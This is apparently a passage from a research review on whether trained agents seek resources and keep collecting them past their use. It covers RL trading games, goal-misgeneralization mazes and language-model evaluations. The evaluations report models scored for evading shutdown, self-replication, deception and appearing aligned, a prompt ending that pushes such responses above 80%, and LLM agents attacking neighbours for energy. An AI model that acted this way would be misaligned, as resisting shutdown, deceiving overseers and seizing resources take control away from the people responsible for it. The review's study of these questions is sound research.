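Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built Fruit Market, a game in which agents cannot use force. Five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers share a map of fruit trees. An Apple Farmer at a ripe apple tree always harvests it immediately, but at a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards.

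Agents trade by posting offers, such as three apples for two bananas. If two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the simulator swaps the fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up its own. Sixteen agents, each with its own network, trained for an average of 800 million steps.

The agents quickly learned to trade. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on exchanging three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rules did not force these prices. Agents could have gained from trade while ignoring supply, because even at the worst price allowed, an Apple Farmer gives up three apples worth a total of 3 points to it and receives a banana worth 8.

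The team then made apples common on the left of the map and bananas common on the right, with a mixed region between them. Some versions had walls between the regions. Agents could trade across thin walls but not walk through them, while thick walls blocked both trade and movement.

| Walls between regions | Bananas per apple, apple-rich region | Mixed region | Banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
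| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin | About 0.67 | About 1 at its centre, with very few trades | About 1.5 |
| Thick | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

Prices followed the local supply, and they differed most where agents could not carry or pass fruit between regions.

The price differences allowed some agents to act as merchants. With thin walls and a full set of trees, agents in the mixed region sold only what they grew. When the team cut the number of trees there to a quarter, some agents began to resell fruit they had bought. Two of the four Banana Farmers in that region resold apples, and they earned 1,289 and 1,185 points per episode. The other two earned 941 and 927. A Banana Farmer that sells an apple gives up 8 points it could have had immediately, so these merchants are perhaps the clearest case in any of the food games of agents acquiring something for its later value.

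Other results did not follow textbook economics. When Johanson and colleagues multiplied the Banana Farmers' reward for apples by up to five, neither the price nor the production of apples rose, although the farmers could have outbid one another for them.

### What trade needed

The offer system gave the agents a good deal of help, and Johanson and colleagues tested how much of it they could remove.

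| Change | What happened to trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Virtually none appeared |
| No penalty for hunger, and farmers can harvest only their own fruit | It appeared, but later |
| Agents drop fruit or give it away instead of posting offers | None appeared |
| Only exactly matching offers lead to a swap | Little or none in 4 of 14 runs |
| Each move costs 1 point instead of 0.25 | It largely disappeared |
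| An older learning algorithm, A2C | None appeared |

Under the hunger penalty, an agent loses 1 point per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but agents trained without it didn't learn to trade. The penalty gave agents a reason to carry a few spare fruit, and an agent with spare fruit would sometimes post an offer by chance and learn what offers do. Without the penalty, agents ate nearly everything immediately and spent much of their time slowly harvesting the fruit they preferred, so they had little to trade.

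Agents built up a reserve of fruit when hunger gave them an immediate reason to. Without a hunger penalty, they did so only in the version where farmers could harvest only their own fruit, and there the reserve appeared at about the time they began to trade. Agents that faced no hunger penalty and could harvest both kinds of fruit carried less than one of each on average, even though carrying fruit had no penalty and a stock would have been valuable to any agent that knew how to trade.

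The agents also clearly failed to discover a useful behaviour. Trading by dropping fruit would have benefited everyone, but it requires two agents to resist eating their fruit at the same time and in the same place, before either has learned that resisting is worthwhile. Random exploration rarely produces that combination. Something similar may hold for agents that don't learn by trial and error in the game. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents built on language models talked and organised public provision, but they made no substantive transfers when they had no means of production.

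### Exchange and theft around a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents learned to trade by dropping food, without any system of offers. Four agents forage on a grid with fruit in the two left corners and greens in the two right corners. At each step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries. It earns 0.1 points if it has only one kind of food and 1 point if it has both.

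A day lasts 24 steps, long enough to empty one patch, and a night lasts another 24. An agent loses up to 10 points per step in the dark unless it stays near a campfire in the centre. Agents therefore tend to spend the night close together, each holding only one of the two foods. They can move, pick up food and put down half a unit at a time.

The agents learned to forage and return to the fire within about 10,000 rounds of training. For the next 45,000 rounds they stayed there and ate the food they had, and then they began to trade. Two agents stood one square apart, each put down half a unit of food, and they swapped places to collect each other's food. In four of the five main trials, the agents formed two pairs that traded this way every night.

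Garbus and Pollack tested the arrangement by taking control of one agent and trying to cheat its partner. In every pair, the partner took back its offer in time. Agents guarded their offers more strictly than the immediate stakes would suggest, since an agent loses about 0.5 points when a half-unit is stolen and gains about 4.5 from a completed exchange. Garbus and Pollack suggest that guarding an offer is worthwhile because it gives the partner a reason to make one in return. Agents guarded less well against outsiders, and an intruder from the other pair took food from seven of the eight pairs.

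In the fifth trial, by contrast, one agent collected both foods and had little need to trade, which left three agents for a two-sided exchange. One of the three had plenty of greens and dropped some away from its trading partner. The third agent went to collect them, and the other two traded undisturbed. When the researchers prevented the agent with plenty of greens from dropping these, the third agent stood in the way of the exchange and took a fruit meant for another agent.

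Anthropologists call a similar pattern tolerated theft, where the holder of a resource lets others take some because defending it would not be worthwhile. "Theft" is a little strong here, because agents in the game cannot take food from each other's hands. Giving up food to avoid interference might be a better description. The behaviour recurred in three of ten further trials with uneven patches.

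In those uneven trials, one kind of patch held six units and the other four. Agents with more food than they could eat dropped some of it, at first often getting nothing in return. Garbus and Pollack note that dropping the surplus brought the same reward as hoarding it. Trade eventually settled near one for one rather than the three-for-two rate one might expect from Fruit Market, and the researchers do not explain why.

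The agents received a direct reward for picking up newly grown food, so only what they did with the food afterwards was emergent. Exchange also depended heavily on the penalty for being away from the campfire in the dark. With a weaker penalty, agents stayed out to collect both foods and traded less. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat, but others seldom gave anything back. Reliable exchange emerged within four days of computing with the penalty, but had not emerged after ten days without it.

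### How closely behaviour followed the conditions

Across the four games, agents that earned reward from food learned very different ways of getting it:

| Condition | What agents learned | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Food grows faster than agents can collect it | To leave each other alone | Gathering |
| Food is scarce and force removes a rival for long | To attack | Gathering |
| Everyone can use force and the shared stock collapses | To attack, which lets the stock recover | Commons game |
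| Only one agent can use force | To hold a territory and conserve its food | Commons game |
| Tastes differ and the simulator guarantees each swap | To trade, and sometimes to resell | Fruit Market |
| Neighbours spend long nights together with different foods | To exchange food and guard their offers | Trading around the campfire |
| An agent has more food than it can eat | To drop some of it | Trading around the campfire |

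We should be careful when comparing rows, because the first two games used deep Q-networks, the other two used different algorithms, and the games differ in many ways besides the conditions listed. Comparisons within each game are much better evidence, because the researchers changed only one or two numbers.

Those comparisons support the discovery claim more strongly than a single behaviour could. In Gathering, attacks became more common as the benefit of attacking grew, and agents facing great abundance did not learn to attack at all. If agents had attacked in only one version of the game, the result might have been a quirk of the network or the map. In the commons game, the same agents gave up force and later returned to it. The reward for firing was zero throughout.

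The pattern also counts against the idea that training gives agents a fixed tendency to acquire. Agents with such a tendency would be expected to fill their inventories in Fruit Market with or without hunger, strip their territory in the commons game, and refuse to part with surplus food at the campfire, but the agents did none of these things.

These experiments don't refute the breadth claim, however, for two reasons. All the agents had nearly the same goal, so the experiments provide little evidence about what agents with other goals would find useful. The agents could also use only a limited amount of resources. "Abundance" in Gathering means that apples grow faster than an agent can pick them up, but an agent whose goal could make use of any amount of money or computing power might never reach the equivalent point.

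Agents can behave peacefully and still seek resources. The merchants in Fruit Market acquired more than their neighbours by trading. Bostrom's thesis concerns whether agents will tend to acquire resources, and it leaves open whether they do so by force, by exchange or by looking after what they have. The food games suggest that the method depends on the circumstances. Similarly, hiders fenced in food only when the fence was short enough, and XLand's agents dominated weak opponents in Chicken but shared with capable ones.

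The breadth claim therefore depends partly on how common scarcity is outside these games and how often one agent can keep others out. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning made dangerous overload more likely. Whether greater sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to population.

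Training partners also affect where agents gather. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) describes cooperators that individually learn to move towards richer patches, which makes them cluster. A measure of this clustering was 24.7 when only the cooperators learned and 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. The clusters disappeared when the researchers removed the learned preference for richer patches.

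Most of these comparisons use agents trained separately for each condition. They show that agents become aggressive when trained with scarce food and peaceful when trained with plenty, but an agent trained in scarcity might keep attacking even when food is plentiful. Leibo and colleagues came close to testing this. To work out the payoffs of fighting and sharing, they took aggressive policies from harsh versions of Gathering and peaceful ones from mild versions, and played them against each other at every level of abundance. They reported how many apples each side collected, but not whether the aggressive agents kept firing once there was enough for everyone.

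## Keys, shields and other things collected past their use

Other researchers have tested directly whether agents keep a habit after it stops being useful, using keys and shields instead of apples. They train an agent in a setting where collecting an object helps it earn reward, then move it to one where collecting more is useless.

Most of these experiments have only one learning agent, so they are poor evidence about contests between agents but better evidence that agents keep collecting things past their use. A hider that locks an unused ramp may be guarding against a seeker that will use it later. In a maze with no other players, an agent that keeps collecting spare keys can't be doing it to protect its supply or to deprive a rival.

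### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it while carrying a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns the agent a reward, but picking up a key earns no reward. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(K,C)$ chests.

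The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents trained with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for hide-and-seek, and learned nothing further during the test.

In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving the remaining chests shut.

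A detour for spare keys usually reduces an agent's discounted reward only slightly, since it delays a chest without losing it. With the discount factor of 0.999 used here, a delay of 50 steps reduces the chest's value by about 5%. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agents took. Their numerical result is a curve of average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. The explanation in terms of keys comes from watching the agents play. The researchers didn't train a comparison agent on the key-rich mazes.

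The mistake with the display also makes "hoarding" a doubtful description. An agent that valued a stock of keys would have no reason to chase keys it already had. A simpler rule, heading for anything that looks like a key, would produce both the surplus and the mistake.

### How training confuses a means with an end

Imagine two policies for this game. A thrifty policy collects keys only until it has enough for the remaining chests. A greedy policy collects every key it can find. With invented but representative numbers, they behave as follows:

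| Policy | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests |
| Greedy | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests | Takes all 10 keys before opening the last chest |

If training contains only mazes of the first kind, the two policies earn the same reward, so reward can't favour either one. Picking up a key is nearly always followed by opening a chest, so the value network learns to predict more reward once the agent has a key, and PPO makes picking up keys more likely. The agent never encounters a useless key in training, so it doesn't learn when to stop collecting them.

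Which policy emerges then depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys is an easier goal to learn because the agent does it more often than it opens chests. The greedy rule is also simpler, since it doesn't require comparing two quantities. In the key-rich maze, $\Delta$ for a fourth key is zero, but the trained policy still responds to keys as it did when every key was useful.

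This is goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct throughout, but the training mazes did not establish what the agent should do with more keys than it needed.

### How many unusual mazes it takes

If the problem is that training never separates the two policies, adding some key-rich mazes should help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using the numbers in the table above, and varied the share $\alpha$ of key-rich mazes in training. They also trained agents only on key-rich mazes, a comparison missing from the original experiment.

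A short calculation shows why a few such mazes may not be enough. Scale the reward so that the best possible result in any maze is at most 1 and the worst is 0. A greedy policy loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each key-rich maze, so its average loss is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha.$$

If 1% of the mazes are key-rich, a greedy policy comes within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training that stops slightly below that best average may therefore never remove the habit of collecting unneeded keys.

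In the experiment, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the mazes were key-rich. The threshold differs between games, and about 1% was enough when a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese rather than to the dish the cheese usually lay on. Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in the video game CoinRun. When the coin always lay at the right-hand end during training, their agents learned to run right and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

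Designers can also search for the revealing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent earns. A greedy agent has high regret in key-rich mazes, so a program that selects mazes with high regret will show it more of them. When the program could calculate the best possible reward exactly, its most flexible version prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share of key-rich mazes tested.

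The program did worse than random selection when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own record. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so its best score there stays low and the program underestimates how much the agent has left to learn.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which collecting too much is more clearly harmful. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing, and an agent can carry up to ten.

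The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had little experience without them.

After the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields. They still took some apples, but they took fewer apples and more shields than the agents trained for 200 steps. The agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they had stopped seeking shields.

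This is the best evidence for persistence among these experiments. Collecting the useless objects left the agent with fewer apples, and the comparison agents show that the same training method can produce an agent that stops collecting them. The random agent provides a baseline for how many shields an agent walks over by accident. For each episode length, the team did ten training runs, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight.

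But the experiment doesn't show how often such habits arise, because Shah and colleagues designed it to produce one. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalled that they knew from the beginning which mechanism they wanted and had to play around with the set-up. The researchers also say in their paper that examples designed this way provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

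### Cutting down the last tree

In another of their experiments, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid. The grid holds at most ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears depends on the number $n$ still standing:

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait at that chance |
|---|---|---|
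| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 million steps |

The agent can do fairly well with only a few trees, but it loses almost everything if it cuts down the last one. The environment never resets, and the agent keeps learning throughout.

At first the agent is so clumsy that the grid usually remains full, and any improvement in chopping brings more reward. As its skill grows, it sometimes has only one to three trees left and keeps chopping. Most copies of the grid lose all their trees, and the agent earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain and to chop readily when there are seven or more. If trees cannot return to an empty grid, the agent never recovers.

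This experiment is weaker evidence for the persistence claim than the shields are. The reward function rewards chopping, so the agent is not treating a means as an end. The agent also loses the habit with further training, although by then the habit has removed most of the reward it needs to learn from. The experiment mainly shows that an agent can create the unfamiliar situation itself, in this case by becoming better at chopping, without being moved to a new test world.

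### Whether more capable systems outgrow the mistake

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that goals can misgeneralize to some degree, but argues that this happens less as systems become more capable and train in a broader range of environments. A simple agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to, since it can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When Thorstad proposed this strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model rejected it because the game rewards opened chests, not keys.

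Thorstad disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He writes that no existing example of goal misgeneralization is nearly extreme enough to support it. That is true of the experiments here, whose worst results are unopened chests, missed apples and an empty grid. But the claim that agents keep collecting things past their use is much more modest, and a few useless shields collected by an agent are enough to confirm it.

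The evidence on training variety supports Thorstad, with one qualification. Longer episodes ended the shield habit, and key-rich mazes ended the key habit. But by default Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, and the agents learned to find their way through unfamiliar mazes without learning when to stop collecting keys, because every training maze had too few. Training must vary the condition that makes the object useful, and designers may not know which condition that is. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which reinforcement learning on some tasks causes failure on others, though only by planting the failure beforehand.

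Later training doesn't necessarily erase what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 maze agents, 96 of which trained first to reach one kind of object and then another. When they later had to choose between pairs of objects, the 96 still showed preferences for colours and shapes from the first stage, even if these played no part in the second goal. An episode ended as soon as the agent reached an object, so the experiment didn't test whether agents accumulate objects. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a habit learned early could survive a change of task.

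The argument from capability relies on a language model's statements about keys, but the persistence claim is about what an agent does with them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. The model was told to reach a goal square in a series of mazes in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the door was removed but the key was left, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

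In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Doing so added no steps if the model followed the route correctly, so the result shows an attraction to keys but not that the model would take extra steps to get one.

These results fall between Thorstad's expectation and the behaviour of the maze agents. The language model left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal. But the key still influenced it, even though its instructions said to reach the goal quickly. The instructions may have contributed, since they also explained at length how keys open doors, even when there was no door. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They tested only one model, on a low reasoning setting, and a stronger model might well ignore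 the key. They also didn't report how many of the unnecessary pickups required extra steps.

An older case involves gathering information instead of objects. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown letters whose values it had to ask for. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as $6+2$, it often asked a needless question like "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher's training was far broader than any maze agent's, but ten examples with the same number of unknowns were enough to produce the mistake.

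How often this kind of confusion occurs and how much damage it can do are separate questions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers AI systems that learn a person's goals by watching their choices, and may mistake a means to one of those goals for a goal in itself. It uses a simple example to show that this mistake leads to highly undesirable outcomes in certain environments. Thorstad is right that nobody has observed a large-scale case, but the experiments were small partly because researchers ran them in small worlds.

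### A persistence test for hide-and-seek and XLand

None of the work discussed here reports this test on hide-and-seek or XLand agents. The closest results are that hide-and-seek agents had no head start when they had to build a shelter for a new task, and that XLand agents scored just as well after a change of goal whether or not they kept their memory. Both are indirect evidence, and neither includes a count of useless acquisitions.

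Shah and colleagues describe persistence in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the rewards it was losing. The agent's habit was following a partner rather than acquiring objects, but the researchers had not intended to train it.

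The test suggested earlier for hide-and-seek, which removes the seekers and penalizes each lock, has two flaws. A hider can't see players outside its line of sight, so an arena without seekers looks the same as one with seekers around the corner, and locking a ramp may be sensible caution. A trained policy that has stopped learning also can't respond to a penalty it has never encountered, so it would look wasteful whatever it had learned.

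Both flaws can be fixed. Baker's team trained some hiders to eat as well as hide. Those hiders already know how to pursue food, so the penalty for locking unneeded objects could be lost food. The seekers could stand in plain view, facing away, and stay still after the preparation phase ends. The arena would need more boxes and ramps than the hiders can lock during preparation. Locking any object after that would take time away from eating without protecting them.

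Four conditions would make the count of late locks interpretable:

| Hider | Seekers after preparation | What the count provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the ordinary food game | Active | The usual rate of locking |
| Trained in the ordinary food game | Motionless | The rate when locking is useless |
| Trained from scratch with motionless seekers | Motionless | The rate without the old habit |
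| Trained on a mixture of both | Motionless | Whether varied training removes the habit |

The persistence claim would gain support if the ordinary hiders kept locking objects and lost food as a result, while the hiders trained with motionless seekers left the objects alone. The ordinary hiders would also have to remain competent at tasks such as finding the food and moving around obstacles. Researchers could then resume training and count the episodes until the locking stopped, because a habit that disappears after a thousand episodes is a much smaller concern than one that lasts ten million.

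XLand would be easier to use, because each agent receives its goal as an input. A researcher could ask an agent to stand on a particular floor, place spheres that the goal doesn't mention along the way, and add a co-player that never moves. Holding or freezing a sphere would then bring no benefit, and each detour would leave the agent fewer steps on the floor where it scores. The researcher could also run the same worlds with goals that require a sphere, to measure how readily the agent picks spheres up when it has a reason to.

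## Language-model agents: does reinforcement learning increase resource seeking?

The hiders, XLand players and foragers all began by acting randomly, but a language-model agent begins with a network trained on human writing, which often describes people hoarding goods and seeking power. When such an agent takes more than it needs, it may be imitating those people, or it may have learned during reinforcement learning that taking more raises its reward.

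One way to tell these apart is to test the same model at several points in training. If reinforcement learning teaches models to acquire resources, they should do so more often after it begins.

### One model at sixteen points in its training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson ran such a test in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026). They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests, and the model earns reward if the answer passes.

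The test was InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs that the model was adopting instrumental goals nobody had asked for. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

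| Training stage | Instrumental rate | Responses counted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 19 |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 26 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 29 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

In Alparslan and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning changed the rate little for several hundred steps and then cut it by about two thirds. Up to step 450, every checkpoint except step 200 stayed between 34% and 41%. They describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall, but ten of the sixteen extra responses at the peak had already appeared after DPO, before reinforcement learning began.

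Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. An exact test on those 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a split this uneven would be unusual if the training had no effect. The paper's own tests on the full scores also show a significant decline, although the p-values in the abstract (0.015 and 0.03) differ from those in the body (0.009 and 0.02).

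In a preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.53% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.37% at the end of training. The p-values were 0.034 and 0.029, but these come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a decline. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, putting both above the customary 0.05. The team didn't test intermediate checkpoints of the larger model, so nobody knows whether its rate rose first.

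### Doubts about the decline

The judging is the weakest part of the study. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses. The two judges agreed on an average of 68.75% of them, with a low of 55.26% at step 200 and a high of 88.16% for the final model.

The judges' 88.16% agreement offers little reassurance, because GPT-4o flagged only 11.84% of the final responses and a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it just as often. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o flagged 25% and the judges agreed on 75%. The two percentages also add up to 100 at eight other checkpoints and come within four points of 100 at the remaining six. The average gap between the judges' scores is nearly equal to GPT-4o's average score, as it would be if Gemini had scored almost everything near zero. The trajectory therefore seems to depend on GPT-4o alone,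 and Gemini may have found hardly any instrumental behaviour at any stage.

The team also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model trained to reason at length may not reach a plan. If later copies reasoned for longer, the limit alone could have lowered the rate. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit.

Alparslan and colleagues checked whether sinister wording explained the pattern. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, and found that tone and two other features of the wording explained about 15% of the variation in scores. They acknowledge that the results cover one model family and that the absolute rates should be interpreted with caution.

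The test also addresses resource seeking only indirectly, because none of the six groups of scenarios concerns acquiring resources as such and the model only describes what it would do. Still, a decline would make sense. A program that checks mathematics gives a model no reward for gathering money or computing power, so $\Delta$ for such things is about zero and the discovery claim predicts no increase.

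### Comparing finished models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It compared models trained in different ways, but two finished models usually also differ in data, size and safety training, so a gap between them can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

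Comparing only finished models can also mislead, because instrumental behaviour may rise and fall during training. In the case of OLMo-3, comparing the fine-tuned model with the step-200 checkpoint would suggest that reinforcement learning increases instrumental behaviour, but comparing it with the final checkpoint would suggest the opposite.

Prompt wording can matter more than either kind of training difference. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to every InstrumentalEval prompt. The first encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and keep control of the resources it needed. The second demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. Qwen3-30B Instruct's rate of instrumental-convergence behavior was 81.69% with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. The version built for longer reasoning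 scored 73.24% and 4.23%. Hoscilowicz advises treating differences of a few percentage points as no clear shift.

### Training models to divide coins

A maths verifier gives no reward for taking things, so the natural comparison is a game that does. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on several such games. In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each claims some coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

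Both agents do best over time if every coin goes to whoever values it more. An agent holds the winning hand half the time, so it averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10\times 10)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0)=50$$

points per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5\times 10)+\tfrac{1}{2}(5\times 1)=27.5.$$

In a single round, an agent with the losing hand has an incentive to claim all ten coins when its partner also claims all ten. Doing so gains the agent 5 points but takes 50 from its partner.

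Standard reinforcement learning in self-play led to the greedy result. Agents told each other honestly which hand they held, then claimed all the coins, and averaged 27.5. They also played greedily in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about dividing hats, books and balls, where they made the highest claim for every item, including those they valued less. Piche and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with scores better than greedy play earns and lost that advantage during training.

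When each agent instead earned the sum of both agents' points, the same algorithm produced agents that averaged 49.9 with each other. But greedy agents exploited them easily, scoring 50.6 to their 17.5. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which teaches them to return good treatment and punish bad, were harder to exploit. They averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, though two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

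This experiment is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make language models take more, and it supports the discovery claim. The models found the selfish strategy despite any cooperative habits they had learned from human text and earlier training. But the reward is based on coins, so claiming them is the agent's goal and not a means to something else. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for the breadth claim.

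### Prompted agents in scarce worlds

Several other groups have put language-model agents into simulated economies without training them further. These simulations can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they show how existing models behave when resources run short.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple agents competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 from each energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with a neighbour or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't tell the agent to survive.

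In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources anywhere. The researchers ran it with the ordinary prompt and again with a sentence added to that prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, ordinary prompt | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
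| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five models, shared energy in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

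Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text embeds survival-oriented habits, and that larger models are more aggressive. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The agents also didn't have to discover that attacking was useful. They were told that they could kill others "to get their energy", and the form they filled in at each step had a line for naming a target. OpenAI's hiders, by contrast, had to learn for themselves why locking a ramp was useful.

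The same study includes something close to a persistence test. In a world with two rich patches of energy, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring, even though moving uses more energy than staying still. This suggests that models differ in when they stop seeking resources, although exploring isn't the same as stockpiling.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) simulates a 30-day economy in which five small language models use up a scarce resource, energy, by thinking. Each response uses energy in proportion to its length and the square root of the model's size, so 1,000 tokens use 30 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by correctly answering easy, medium or hard questions. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent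 donates some.

The researchers told agents to maximise either their own energy or everyone's combined. With the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others, sometimes running out themselves. With the individual goal, agents sometimes gave one another self-serving advice, but they rarely chose sabotage, even in a version where sabotage required few resources.

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language models failed to preserve the shared renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier test. By contrast, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents sharing network capacity tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a game in which both sides could gain. A group can also exhaust a shared resource because its members fail to coordinate, even if none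 of them is particularly prone to hoarding.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

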